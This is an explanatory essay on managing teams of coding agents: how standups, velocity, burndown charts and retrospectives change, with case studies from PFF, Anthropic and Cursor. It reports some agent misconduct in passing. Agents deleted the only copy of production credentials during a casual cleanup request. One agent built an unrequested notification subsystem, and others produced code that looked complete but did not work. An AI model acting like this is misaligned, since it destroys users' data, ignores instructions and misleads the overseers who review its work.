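# Managing teams of coding agents: how tracking, specifying and reviewing work change when software agents write the code

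## Coding agents and how software teams have tracked progress

A coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase, edits its files, runs commands and tests, and works towards a goal without a person approving each step. Many engineers now direct several at once. Software teams have long tracked their progress with routines designed for code written by people.

Suppose an engineer at an online shop writes out six small jobs before going home, one of which is to add a button that lets customers download their order history, and starts an agent on each. By morning, five proposed changes to the shop's code (pull requests) are waiting for her, each with a summary, a list of altered files and a log of the agent's tests. The sixth agent stopped at two in the morning because its instructions did not cover refunded orders. She wrote none of this code and has not read any of it yet. Osmani (2026)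 describes this routine in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, a write-up of a talk on running many agents, as "Assign a task, close your laptop, return to a pull request."

### What an agent does in a run

A run is one unattended stretch of work by an agent, from instruction to result. It starts from a specification, or spec, which is a written statement of what the agent should build, what it should leave alone and how someone will check the result. For the download button, the spec might require a spreadsheet file with the date, items and total of every order, and rule out any other change to the order page. It might also include one acceptance check, that a customer with three orders gets a file with three rows, none from another customer's account.

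The model at the centre of an agent only produces text, and the software around it, which engineers call the harness, acts on that text. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a command. The harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the model then writes another request. A long run may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

A run usually follows the same order. The agent reads the spec and any standing instructions, which are files such as AGENTS.md where the team records its conventions, and searches the codebase for the places the change will touch. It then drafts a plan. Some products, such as Google's Jules, wait for a person to approve the plan before writing any code. The agent then edits the files and runs the test suite, a set of small programs that each run one piece of the software and compare the result with the expected one.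 If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and tries again. *Building an AI-native engineering team*, a guide from OpenAI, which sells such an agent, describes single runs that produce a whole feature this way, with its tests and documentation. When every test passes, the engineer knows that the code satisfies those tests, some of which the agent may have written earlier in the run.

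Agents editing the same files would overwrite each other's work, so each needs its own copy. Git, which most teams use to record the history of their code, provides these copies as worktrees. A worktree is an extra folder, tied to the same project history, where an agent works on its own branch, or separate line of changes. Cloud products go further and give each agent its own virtual machine. Either way, if two agents rewrite the same function, their changes will still conflict when somebody tries to combine the branches.

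The finished work arrives as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the engineer can compare line by line with the existing code before it joins the shared codebase. She can comment on it and have the agent revise it, reject it, or merge it. After the merge, her colleagues build on the change and it may reach customers in the next release, which is why OpenAI's guide leaves the final review and the merge to engineers even when another agent has done a first review.

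A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and an overnight run fills that window with old errors and abandoned attempts. Osmani describes a common remedy, the "Ralph Loop", which the programmers Geoffrey Huntley and Ryan Carson popularised. The agent picks one small task from a list, implements it, runs the checks and, if they pass, commits the change (saves it to the project's history). The harness then clears the context, and the agent starts the next task. The commit history, progress log, task list and standing instructions stay in files, so they survive the reset. The engineer can read the same files in the morning to see what happened overnight.

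### How teams of people keep track

In a team of people, whoever wrote a change is usually easy to reach, remembers writing it and can answer for it. The usual tracking routines rely on this. Many of them come from Scrum, a framework that Schwaber and Sutherland founded in the early 1990s. *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) starts from the premise that nobody can know in advance how complex work will go, so a team should often review what has happened and adjust. A Scrum team typically has ten or fewer members and works in sprints, which are fixed periods of a month or less. One member, the product owner, keeps the product backlog, an ordered list of everything the product needs.

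Each sprint starts with sprint planning. The team decides why the sprint is worth doing, which backlog items to take on and how to build them, often splitting them into pieces that take a day or less. The people who will do the work also estimate its size. Many teams estimate in story points, a relative scale on which a 5-point item should take about five times the effort of a 1-point item. A manager who attends learns what the team expects to finish and, from disagreements over size, which items it does not yet understand.

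Velocity is the number of points a team completes per sprint. A team that finished 28, 33 and 29 points in its last three sprints has an average velocity of 30. If 120 points remain before a release, its manager can expect the work to take about four more sprints. Points have meaning only within the team that estimates them, so comparing two teams' velocities is worthless. Teams added story points and velocity to Scrum themselves. Neither appears in *The Scrum Guide*, although Schwaber and Sutherland do observe there that developers forecast with more confidence when they know their past performance.

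A burndown chart plots the remaining work against the days of the sprint. With 30 points to do in ten working days, steady progress would leave 15 after day five. If the chart shows 24, the manager learns halfway through the sprint that the team will probably not finish, while there is still time to drop some of the work. Schwaber and Sutherland call such charts useful but say they do not replace experience.

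The ticket board is the most literal of these tools. Each piece of work has a card, which sits in a column such as "to do", "in progress", "in review" or "done". The board shows a manager who has taken on what and where cards are piling up. The "done" column needs a shared rule, or people will move their cards into it at different stages. Scrum's rule is the Definition of Done, a written description of the quality that finished work must have. An item that falls short goes back to the backlog, and the team cannot present it at the sprint review, where stakeholders look at the sprint's results.

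Most teams also hold a standup, which Scrum calls the Daily Scrum. It lasts fifteen minutes and takes place at the same time and place every working day. In its classic form, each developer answers three questions: what they did yesterday, what they will do today and what stands in their way. The 2020 edition of the Scrum Guide dropped the questions, which Scrum Inc., a training company, describes as effective but too prescriptive. The meeting lets a manager find out within a day that someone is stuck, instead of at the end of the sprint. Strictly, the meeting is for the developers, who use it to replan their next day of work, and a manager who comes to collect status reports changes its purpose.

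Code review comes from general programming practice rather than from Scrum. Before a change merges, a second engineer reads the pull request and objects to anything that looks wrong. According to OpenAI's guide, developers spend an average of two to five hours a week on code review. The manager learns from review whether the code is sound and gets some assurance that at least two people understand it.

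The sprint ends with a retrospective, which lasts up to three hours for a one-month sprint. The team discusses what went well, what problems came up and which mistaken assumptions it had worked from. The manager learns from this what is slowing work down and what the team plans to change.

Nearly all of these signals are by-products of human work. A point estimate represents expected human effort, and a standup answer relies on someone's memory of the previous day, so both become much less informative once agents do the work overnight.

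### How far agents had spread by late 2026

In September 2026, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, the largest platform for shared code, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual *Octoverse* report (2026). EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents started 110 million pull requests that month, roughly six times the March number. These rounded figures suggest that the number started without an agent also grew, from about 90 million to well over 100 million. GitHub itself sells coding agents, and the counts don't show how many of the agents' pull requests were merged.

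The leading laboratories are much further along in using coding agents. Anthropic disclosed in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2 for its planned stock-market listing, that its Claude models wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. According to the same filing, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Both figures come from a company that sells Claude and was addressing investors. The 45-fold figure also measures the volume of code, which does not necessarily mean 45 times as much useful software.

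The number of agents one engineer runs varies widely. Osmani (2026), in *Your AI coding agents need a manager*, reported in January that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's agent Claude Code, kept five sessions open on his own machine and another five to ten in the browser. Osmani treated that as an extreme. He himself ran four or five agents in the background on simpler tasks and three to five local sessions that he followed closely. By December the upper figure had risen. The engineering director of Kiro, Amazon Web Services' coding agent, told Doerrfeld (2026), in *One engineer, 50 agents*, that a single engineer on her team might have as many as 50 running at once. The two counts measure slightly different things. Cherny's are sessions that a person opened and returns to, while the Kiro team uses software that coordinates several agents at once, some planning or writing code and others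 reviewing it.

### Two people called manager

With numbers like these, the word "manager" now covers two jobs. The first is done by an engineer who directs agents: writing the specs, starting the runs, answering the agents' questions and deciding what to merge, usually with no human reports. The second is the traditional engineering manager's job. This manager is responsible for several such engineers, including their workload and development, and for what the team delivers, and mostly sees the agents' work through those engineers.

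The engineer at the online shop has to find out whether the new download could show one customer another's orders. Her engineering manager wants to know whether the release will still go out on Friday, and whether the engineer can review five pull requests before lunch without approving some she hasn't properly checked. The manager can't find this out by watching the agents, because eight engineers each working as Osmani does would have between 56 and 80 sessions open in total.

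The best evidence on both jobs so far comes from Anthropic, an unusual workplace with a commercial interest in the subject. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Waiting for a person's input accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an article on the study. The share of employees' interactive sessions spent managing agents, for instance building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%.

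Even so, the median Anthropic employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before. This is partly because the company grew and hired more people for nontechnical roles, but the increase was still 16% among technical staff who don't supervise anyone.

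## Deciding which team meetings to keep, change or drop

Some of the extra meeting time at Anthropic may be necessary, and some may be left over from when people wrote the code. A manager can separate the two by asking what each meeting assumes about the work. Jedda (2026), in *Engineering management after the cost of code collapsed*, examined the assumptions behind rules that engineering directors commonly repeat, such as getting consensus before committing to a design. About half of the rules rested on assumptions that stopped being true once language models made code easy to produce. The assumptions behind the rest still held, and a few of those rules had become more important.

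That proportion is one director's judgement from a year of notes, and many of the rules have nothing to do with meetings. The reason for a practice is a more useful guide. Practices that depend on code being slow and expensive to write need another look, but those that depend on how people coordinate, build trust, allocate attention or check correctness do not, even if they feel dated. Jedda thinks many teams decide by feel instead, and end up dropping practices that slow work down for good reason while keeping useless ones.

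To audit a meeting, a team writes down which decision the meeting helps someone make, and what has to be true of the work for it to help. It then checks that assumption against the last few weeks by asking whether anyone changed their plan because of the meeting, or learned something there that they could not have read beforehand. If the assumption holds, the team keeps the meeting. If only part of it holds, the team cuts the meeting down to that part. Otherwise, the team drops the meeting after agreeing where to get any information it still needs.

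In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung (2026) recalls a weekly review that failed such a test. Attendees looked up from their laptops to give their own status, then went back to their screens. When she asked why they were having the meeting, the team realised it was unnecessary and cancelled it.

### The standup and the sampling argument

The standup is harder to judge because people use it both to report their status and to adjust their plans to one another, and these uses depend on different assumptions.

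As a status report, a standup describes the work at one moment, and the team relies on that description until the next day. This works only if little changes in between. In a team of five people with day-long items, perhaps five items change between standups, and each person can describe their own. *The Standup Is Lying*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, points out that a group of agents can change the state of the work completely in that time.

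Suppose five agents run around the clock and each changes task every 90 minutes. Each agent changes task 16 times in 24 hours, which makes 80 changes for the five. At half past nine the engineer can report the five current tasks, but nobody can reconstruct the 75 earlier changes unless the software kept a log.

The number of changes between two reports equals the number of agents multiplied by the time between reports, divided by the time each agent spends on a task. To get back to five changes per report, this team would have to meet every 90 minutes, day and night. Schwaber and Sutherland's 2017 Scrum Guide warns against inspecting work so often that the inspection gets in the way of the work.

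Checking on agents only at a daily meeting also delays help. The online shop's sixth agent stopped at 2:00 a.m. over refunded orders. If the engineer first hears of it at a 9:30 a.m. standup, the agent has been idle for seven and a half hours, enough time for five 90-minute tasks. An agent that stops at a random time waits twelve hours on average for the next daily meeting. Developers seldom lose that much time, because when they get stuck they can ask a colleague or work on something else.

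More meetings would not solve this. Most of the 80 changes need nobody's attention, so reading them all out would waste time even if it were possible. The software can instead record each change as it happens and alert someone to the few that need attention.

But the sampling argument applies only to things that change quickly. Priorities, customers' complaints and who is about to alter the payments code still change about as fast as before, and a daily conversation can keep up with them. tianpan.co gives the example of an engineer who tells the standup "I'm working on the auth refactor" (a rewrite of the login code) when three of five agent branches have merged, one has been abandoned and one is waiting on an unreliable test. This is nearly useless as a report on the agents, but a colleague who was about to change the login code would still want to hear it.

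Several adaptations of Scrum for agents therefore keep the standup for people. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, leaves the meeting's structure unchanged. Team members report on the agent tasks they own, and the agents do not take part. In *SDAD*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) see no need for a standup in an automated pipeline, but consider short human ones useful for blockers, dependencies and problems that need escalating. Neither paper tests its advice on real teams. *Employee Performance when Implementing Agile Practices in an IT Workforce* (2025) provides a little evidence from human teams, as its interviewees valued standups for following progress and finding blockers. Automatic updates can cover progress and some blockers, but when an agent is waiting for a decision from another department, a person still needs to get it.

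Developers may also use standups to make promises to each other. *The Evolution of Agile*, by the IT services company Coforge, argues that a developer who says "I will complete the authentication module today" is making a commitment to colleagues. An engineer can still promise to review a colleague's change by noon, but promising that an agent will finish by then is riskier, since the engineer controls only its instructions.

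Most teams need to change their standup. They can move status updates to a board that updates automatically and use the meeting for decisions they need from one another. After two weeks, the team can list what anyone first learned in the meeting. If the list is nearly empty, the team can hold the meeting weekly or drop it. An engineer who works alone with agents doesn't need a standup.

*The AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development Manifesto* (2026) goes further and proposes that teams coordinate "through shared context, not through calendars". People and agents would consult the same continually updated specifications and maps of the system. Britto, Palmgren and colleagues, most of whom work at the telecoms company Ericsson, where many teams build one large system, present this as a vision and report no results from a team that has tried it.

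### Planning, velocity and the burndown chart

Sprint planning allocates developers' limited time. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) observes that planning methods from waterfall, in which each phase finishes before the next begins, to agile all treated human effort as the scarce resource. Agents make human effort less of a limit on writing code, but they do much less to relieve people of deciding what the software should do, combining changes and accepting the risk of a release.

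Estimating how long each item will take to code is therefore mostly a waste of meeting time. The team still has to choose a goal and decide which items serve it, but now it also has to budget the time people need for checking. If four engineers can each set aside six hours a week for review, and a proper check takes an hour, they can accept at most 24 changes a week, however many their agents produce. Starting 60 would create a queue or tempt someone to approve changes without reading them.

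Bara builds this limit into planning. Every item gets a named human owner and an estimate that includes validation, and if the team lacks the people to validate the work, it must plan less work rather than reduce validation. For work that an agent produces and a person reviews in full, Bara suggests allowing 15% to 30% of the effort for the specification and 30% to 60% for validation. These ranges are reasoned guesses that nobody has yet calibrated. In Bara's illustrative scenario, a piece of server code that once took 8 story points takes 5 with an agent, a smaller saving than the team first imagined.

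Faster checking won't remove the limit entirely. Jedda distinguishes checks that a machine can run, which are getting faster, from deciding whether the code implements the policy the business needs. Someone also has to approve the change and answer for it if it is wrong, and Jedda does not expect that to get faster.

Nguyen and Nguyen call the two-week sprint obsolete because, they say, models compress 80 hours of development into minutes. AWS, which sells coding agents, replaces sprints in its method with "bolts" lasting hours or days. In *AI Co-Developing and the SDLC*, datamase gives some first-hand support for shorter cycles, describing a team that by the end of 2025 was taking days to deliver features that had once taken several sprints.

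But a sprint also sets a date when stakeholders look at the product and can change its direction. The time customers and sales managers need to form an opinion has not fallen as much as the time needed to write code. Schwaber and Sutherland already allow releases before the sprint ends, so a team can merge work every day and still meet users every two weeks. It should not hold finished work back until the end of the sprint.

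Forecasting from velocity depends on a point representing a roughly stable amount of effort. Bara notes that the same item may take two hours with AI or sixteen without, and that checking time also varies. A team with 120 points left before a release would forecast two more sprints if it completed 60 points in the last one because its agents finished routine jobs quickly. The same team, with the same tools, would forecast almost five if it completed 25 because a difficult database change took up its reviewers' time.

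Jedda adds that velocity has become easier to inflate, because the easiest way to raise it is to generate volume. Before dropping velocity, a manager can test how well the average of earlier sprints predicts the latest few. If the predictions are close, perhaps because review sets a steady pace, velocity still works as a forecast. If they are far off, the team should drop it. Either way, velocity does not measure how productive the agents are. Accepted changes and results for customers are better starting points for that.

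The problem with burndown charts is narrower and depends on what the team counts as finished when agents do the work. If the team removes points when an agent opens a pull request, a 30-point sprint can look almost complete on its second morning even though nobody has reviewed any of the code. tianpan.co makes a similar complaint, that burndown charts now count the part of the work that takes little effort.

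Agents can increase the amount of code much more than the number of releases. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which autonomous agents raised the number of commits by 180% and the number of releases by 30%. By those figures, each release now involves more than twice as many commits as before. A chart of commits would have shown output nearly tripling, although customers saw very little of that increase.

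Under Scrum's Definition of Done, an unreviewed pull request would not normally count as finished, so the team can keep the burndown chart and take points off only when someone has accepted the work. A stricter rule, from tianpan.co, is to wait until a change has survived two weeks without being reverted. That is a reasonable measure of quality, but hardly any points would come off the chart during a two-week sprint. The chart remains useful for a team with a fixed list of work and a deadline, such as a Friday release, but a team that takes up jobs as they arrive has no such list to track.

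### The retrospective

A retrospective depends on people remembering their work, reflecting on it and behaving differently afterwards. An agent does not meet these conditions. Its context may be cleared after every task, and it will repeat a mistake next week unless someone changes its instructions or the checks on its work. Bara concludes that agents cannot take part in a retrospective as members who can change their behaviour.

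Agents can still supply evidence by searching run logs for repeated failures before the meeting. These logs are far more complete than anyone's memory of a fortnight. Bara would then have people discuss whether they gave agents too much or too little freedom, whether they correctly estimated the work of checking and whether anyone is losing skills. The scenario adds fifteen minutes to the usual discussion for this.

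The timing of retrospectives needs to change too. In the invented example of five agents, ten days of continuous work produce 800 changes of state. An error in the standing instructions could affect any of them, so whoever finds one should correct it that day instead of saving it for a meeting at the end of the sprint. The retrospective is then needed only for patterns that take several weeks to show up, and once a month may be enough.

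### A pilot that dropped the Scrum meetings

PFF, an American sports data company, tried a more radical version from January to March 2026. It had about 200 employees and 20 engineers in India, Spain and the United States, and it was falling behind its competitors. Many of its customers wanted a better tool for simulating the American football draft, in which teams take turns picking new players, but PFF had been concentrating on sports betting. Spitz (2026), the company's chief technology officer, explains in the talk *Agents Don't Do Standups* how two engineers rebuilt the tool with agents. One was the company's strongest frontend engineer, who works on what users see, and the other was one of its strongest full-stack engineers, who work on every layer of the software.

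Spitz asked how the company could make its agents faster, rather than how each engineer could produce more. An agent first developed a spec by interviewing the people involved. After they commented on it, the agent wrote a short design document modelled on the company's earlier ones, and the engineers commented on that too. Software then created the tickets, followed by the pull requests. Where possible, it arranged the tickets so that they did not block one another, and it flagged those that did.

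| Scrum practice | What the PFF pilot did instead |
|---|---|
| Sprint planning | Stopped estimating tickets. Spitz expects to estimate the cost of model use instead once vendors stop subsidising it. |
| Backlog refinement | Settled the details in comments on the spec and the design document. |
| Standup | Let pull requests update the tickets automatically. |
| Retrospective | Relied on customer surveys and measures such as deployment frequency, and asked engineers to raise problems at once. |

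Opening a pull request moved its ticket to "in progress", sending it for review moved the ticket to "in review", and merging it closed the ticket. Spitz acknowledged that teams could have done this before agents existed, but said it had become a little easier.

These rules have two gaps. If an agent stops before it opens a pull request, as the one at the online shop did, its ticket doesn't move and looks the same on the board as work that nobody has started. Tickets also close at the merge, but PFF's testing agent checks the acceptance criteria afterwards, on a staging server (a private copy of the live system), so a closed ticket at PFF may still fail its acceptance check.

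The pilot also held more meetings than the talk's title suggests. Every other day, the engineers met colleagues from product and data science for half an hour to an hour to discuss what they had just built. Over two weeks, these meetings took between two and a half and five hours, at least as much as the two and a half hours that daily fifteen-minute standups would have taken, and they involved a wider group of people. PFF did save the time that other teams spend on planning and retrospectives.

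Spitz reported large gains. The two engineers deployed new code five times a day, while a team of about ten deployed once every five days. Output per engineer was ten times as high, on a measure that combined ticket count and code complexity. The pair took under two months to finish a set of features that the company had expected to take four, and one of them was free for other work within the first month. Customers rated the result 8.6 out of 10 on average, compared with roughly 7 to 7.5 for earlier work.

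The smallest and most concrete of these figures is that the features took about half the expected time. But that compares the actual time with an estimate, since nobody built the same features the old way. Spitz himself said that the 25-fold figure partly reflects team size, because small teams deploy more easily. It also reflects a decision to release early, minimal versions, which splits the same work into more deployments. Spitz did not disclose how the tenfold figure weights tickets against complexity. Software created the tickets in the pilot, so it could have raised the count just by dividing the work into smaller tickets.

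The customer scores are the best kind of evidence here because they are about the product rather than the amount of code. Spitz called the surveys statistically significant but didn't give the sample size or the questions. PFF had also switched to building something its customers had been asking for, which could have raised the scores on its own.

The pilot's main limitation is that it cannot isolate the effect of dropping the meetings, because it changed the people, tools, team size and process all at once. Its two engineers were also among the best in the company, and might have managed without sprint planning even before coding agents. Spitz advises starting with the strongest engineers on systems that are not critical and expanding slowly. He thinks the change will be much harder for a company with 1,000 engineers than for one with 20.

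The pilot shows that a small, expert team could go three months without the standard Scrum meetings and still ship features to a widely used product. The team used written designs, automatic tickets and frequent conversations with colleagues outside engineering.

### How the Claude Code team plans

The team that builds Claude Code at Anthropic made a less sweeping change. Fung, who directs its engineering, says the "pretty good six month roadmap" the team wrote soon after she joined was out of date by month three because Claude Code had changed the work so much.

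Fiona Fung's team moved to what she calls just-in-time planning. Engineers build a prototype, give it to colleagues and act on their feedback, instead of writing long design documents and holding many product reviews. They now discuss much of the design around the prototype or in the pull request. According to *Lessons from Fiona Fung*, a second-hand collection of her advice, planning became a light monthly exercise with a weekly check on priorities.

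Long roadmaps made sense when building the wrong thing was expensive enough to justify months of planning. When a prototype takes a day, trying an idea can be quicker than debating it. This holds only for things a team can try quickly and undo. A change to how a bank stores its customers' balances still deserves a long discussion, even if an agent could write it quickly.

Anthropic lets small groups within the team decide whether to hold standups and how to plan, rather than imposing a new set of meetings. Everyone has explicit permission to question old processes and get rid of them. A few principles are compulsory, including that every team member uses the product.

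Anthropic sells Claude Code, and Fung was speaking at its own event. She did not compare the team's results before and after it changed its planning. The team is also an unusual model for others. Its users include its own colleagues, so a prototype can get useful feedback the same afternoon, which a team building hospital software could not expect. It also makes unusually heavy use of agents. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that Claude Tag, an agent that works from the chat program Slack, lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. Finally, a six-month plan might have become outdated at any company competing in AI that year, whether or not agents wrote its code.

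### The case for more discipline

Other practitioners think agents need more of the agile process. Microsoft's *Agentic-Agile* (2026), a post by one of its technology strategists, describes what goes wrong when developers simply prompt an agent and see what comes back. They have no backlog, so they discover the work as they go along, and no definition of done, so they end a session when they feel satisfied. On a large project, the agents' behaviour drifts between sessions, and code that works in isolation breaks when combined with the rest. The post argues that a better model does not solve this because it still lacks the acceptance criteria.

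The author learned this from Minthe, a personal project to build an AI chief of staff. Agents kept updating the design documents, which gradually diverged from the original specs, and other agents that read both got confused. The author moved each feature into an issue, GitHub's form of ticket, with its own acceptance criteria, and the agents treated the issue as a locked specification. They worked in waves, which are batches of parallel tasks with a review between batches. Automated checks were in place only after faults had built up over several waves, and the team had to reopen finished features and develop them again.

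The evidence comes mainly from the author's own projects, although the author reports that the method also worked on several unrelated ones. The post includes no measurements, and most of its examples use GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft sells. Still, the failures it describes are specific, and its account of late checks includes a setback the author experienced.

This conflicts very little with what PFF did. Both used written specs, acceptance criteria, tickets with explicit dependencies and small deliveries. The workflow in the Microsoft post goes from planning to issue, implementation, review, merge and documentation, with no standup or story points. Its retrospective began as an agent task, in which the agent read session files, commit logs and pull requests to find what the team could improve.

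A team could also follow two other calls for discipline without adding a meeting. Stanford WebCamp's *Ai Agents Anthromorphized*, a conference session, proposes to bring "Agile-style discipline" to agents through text files that preserve a project's history and tell each agent how to start and end a session. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026), a case study of one of its own authors, concludes that a team can sustain the speed of agents with strong controls in place. AWS's method combines both positions by abolishing the sprint but having stakeholders meet to review and validate an agent's plan before it goes ahead.

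So the two sides mostly agree that the team should know what it is building, notice trouble early, check the result and learn from mistakes. They differ over how much of this requires people to meet at fixed times. Woolston (2026), writing for the training organisation Scrum.org, concedes in *Why Professional Scrum is as Relevant as Ever* that "mechanical implementations of Scrum", which merely orchestrate people and work, are under pressure.

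Scrum's founders, Schwaber and Sutherland, are stricter about what a team may leave out, writing that omitting elements of the framework "covers up problems and limits the benefits of Scrum". *AI Is Rewiring Scrum Teams, But Not Scrum* (2026), also from Scrum.org, argues that Scrum's feedback loops matter more now that AI amplifies what people produce. That claim is plausible, but it supports fast feedback in any form, and PFF's conversations every other day would provide that at least as well as a fortnightly review.

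The founders' warning applies most strongly to dropping the retrospective. PFF asks engineers to raise a problem as soon as it appears, which suits a broken test or an ambiguous ticket, but some problems develop too gradually to be noticed on a particular day. On Bara's imaginary team, a developer mentions at a retrospective that they have not written a unit test from scratch in three months. The team then schedules a round of testing without AI so that its members can still judge the agents' tests. This problem would not have come up in a ticket or customer survey. The team had been using AI for four months by then, longer than the whole PFF pilot.

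## How an unclear specification becomes a subsystem nobody needed

People also catch misunderstandings in meetings, often by accident. If a developer mentions at a standup that she has nearly finished the notification templates, somebody will ask what templates she means. An agent working overnight has no such conversation, so a misreading at ten in the evening can shape everything it writes until morning.

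### From one sentence to a notification service

Suppose some of the online shop's customers have thousands of orders, and the export file takes several minutes to prepare after they click the download button. The engineer adds a sentence to the spec: "Notify users when the export finishes." She means one short email, sent with the function that already sends order confirmations, but she does not write that down.

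The agent has to decide what "notify" means before it can write any code. It finds no general notification system in the codebase and decides to build one, which is a plausible guess because many large shops have one. Each part then leads to another. Messages need wording, so the agent adds templates. Some customers may not want messages, so it adds a preferences page and a database table to store their choices. Messages sometimes fail to arrive, so it adds a queue that resends them. These additions are all reasonable, but they solve problems that one plain email would hardly have raised.

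The agent also writes tests. One checks that a customer who has opted out receives nothing, and another that the queue retries a failed message after five minutes. They all pass, because the agent wrote the tests and the code from the same reading of the spec. The tests can show that the notification service works, but not that the shop wanted one. The engineer's acceptance check passes too, since it covers only the contents of the file.

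In the morning the engineer has five pull requests to review. The one that adds the notification service has a tidy summary and all its tests pass, so she merges it. Later that week another agent is assigned a feature that tells customers when a refund has gone through. It searches the codebase, finds the notification service and uses it, as a good developer would. A third agent adds the preferences page to the account menu. By the time the engineer asks why a small shop has a retry queue, she can't delete it without reworking two other features.

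Doernenburg (2026), in *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, saw an early mistake spread similarly, on a much smaller scale. He wanted CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether software builds have succeeded, to work with the code-hosting service GitLab as it already did with GitHub. In the existing code an access token (a kind of password) was optional, but the agent's new functions required one. The code still compiled, and the mistake came to light only in the next task, when the agent built a screen for users who might have no token. Doernenburg pasted in the error message. The right repair was to make the token optional by adding a single question mark to the function's declaration, but the agent left the faulty functions alone and passed them an empty string, a workaround that every later use would have had to copy.

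Software can also look finished when it is not. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built other agents from written requirements. Recurring failures included software that handled only the visible cases and code that looked complete but had no working functionality behind it.

### How much work a wrong guess can spoil

A rough formula gives the scale of the problem:

*work at risk = rate of production × delay before anyone looks*

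In a hypothetical example, a developer who writes 150 lines a day and shows them to a colleague after one day puts 150 lines at risk. An agent that writes 500 lines an hour for eight hours before anyone looks puts 4,000 at risk, about 27 times as many. If the developer also works an eight-hour day, the delay is the same and the difference comes entirely from speed. To limit the risk to 150 lines, the engineer would have to check the agent's work every 18 minutes.

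This is an upper limit. Most of the 4,000 lines may be fine, and early guesses matter most, because a wrong guess at the start of the last hour affects only 500 lines. The number of lines is also a poor measure of the damage, since an agent can delete 4,000 lines in a minute and write a replacement within hours. The engineer's time matters more, because she has to read enough of the code to see that she doesn't want it, and then separate it from the features that rely on it. The delay therefore lasts until someone recognises the mistake, and if she opens the pull request at nine, sees the passing tests and merges it, the amount at risk keeps growing.

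Some damage is unrelated to the volume of code agents write. In one test from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four agents received a casually worded request to clean up a folder of five files. Two of the files were obviously rubbish, and one held the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the agents deleted the credentials.

### Why people usually stop sooner

A developer given the same sentence about notifications would probably ask whoever wrote it, which takes a minute. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes an experienced engineer who first works out which gaps she can fill herself, then asks about the ones with many plausible answers, where a wrong choice would waste hours.

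Often she would not need to ask. She may remember that customers complained last spring about too many emails, or that the shop has never sent a text message. Nobody wrote these things down because everybody on the team knew them.

The effort involved also deters her from overbuilding. A notification service might take her three weeks, and by the second day she would have to explain why a small job had become a large one. An agent takes an hour to write another 500 lines. People do overbuild, which programmers have long called gold-plating, but they lose evenings and miss deadlines when they do.

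An agent may still need to build things the spec doesn't mention. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, Edward Yang (ezyang) imagines asking an agent for a command-line calculator. The agent writes it, then adds automated tests, crash reporting and usage data collection. For a short personal script, these additions would be absurd. If the calculator were going out to users, Yang thinks it would be negligent to leave out the tests. Crash reporting might still be too much for a calculator, but it is essential for a more complicated program whose failures are hard to reproduce. Collecting usage data would be wildly inappropriate in an open-source calculator that works offline, but could make sense in a company's internal tool.

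The extra code could be identical in each case, but whether it belongs depends on who will use the program and what happens when it fails. An agent often cannot learn these things from the codebase. A bank that has to warn customers about suspicious payments would need the notification service's retry queue, and an agent that wrote code to send one email without retrying would have built too little.

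Yang also notes that people expect a senior engineer and a coding agent to start work differently. A senior engineer hired to lead a large project would spend the first weeks reading code and documents, talking to people and doing small starter tasks. A coding agent that began by asking about partner teams and the company's priorities for the half-year would seem odd. So some of the context is missing because nobody expects the agent to ask for it.

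### What Cursor learned from building a browser

Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, ran into both kinds of mistake on a much larger scale. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a research project in which thousands of agents built a web browser. The system once ran for a week without human intervention, and at its peak it made about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin found that so much time and computing power amplified the effects of everything, including unclear instructions, as the formula for work at risk would predict.

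Browsers have to follow long published standards. The early instructions focused on implementing these standards and fixing bugs, without ranking the features by importance. The agents worked at length on features that hardly any website uses. The team had also assumed reasonable speed, but the agents balanced it against their other goals only after the team gave explicit instructions and enforced time limits.

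The first version was a simple browser without JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. Its architecture could not be extended into a full browser, which Lin calls a failure of the initial specification. An agent that is told only about its current task has no reason to design for later ones.

Lin generally concludes that agents follow instructions strictly, even bad ones, but one of the examples fits this rather badly. The agents were instructed to build the browser from scratch, and they still imported some ready-made libraries. In a later run, the team listed the forbidden libraries, which solved the problem. That is good evidence that clearer instructions help, but the agents had arguably ignored a fairly clear instruction the first time. The project was also not a controlled experiment, because the team changed the models, the instructions and how it coordinated the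 agents during the project.

### Whether agents ask when something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this more carefully by removing information from the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real issues from Python projects, each with tests that a correct solution must pass. One language model shortened the descriptions, cutting details such as error messages and code snippets, and another played the user, answering questions from the full text. When required to ask questions, all six models tested solved more of the shortened tasks, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of its score on the full descriptions.

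When the instructions allowed questions but didn't require them, most of the models seldom asked any. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked no questions on 81% of the shortened tasks, and the newer Sonnet 4 asked none on 44%. When the instructions stressed that questions were critical to success, Sonnet 4's share fell to 18%. The same wording had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked. Llama 3.1, by contrast, asked questions on 93% of the tasks whose descriptions were already complete.

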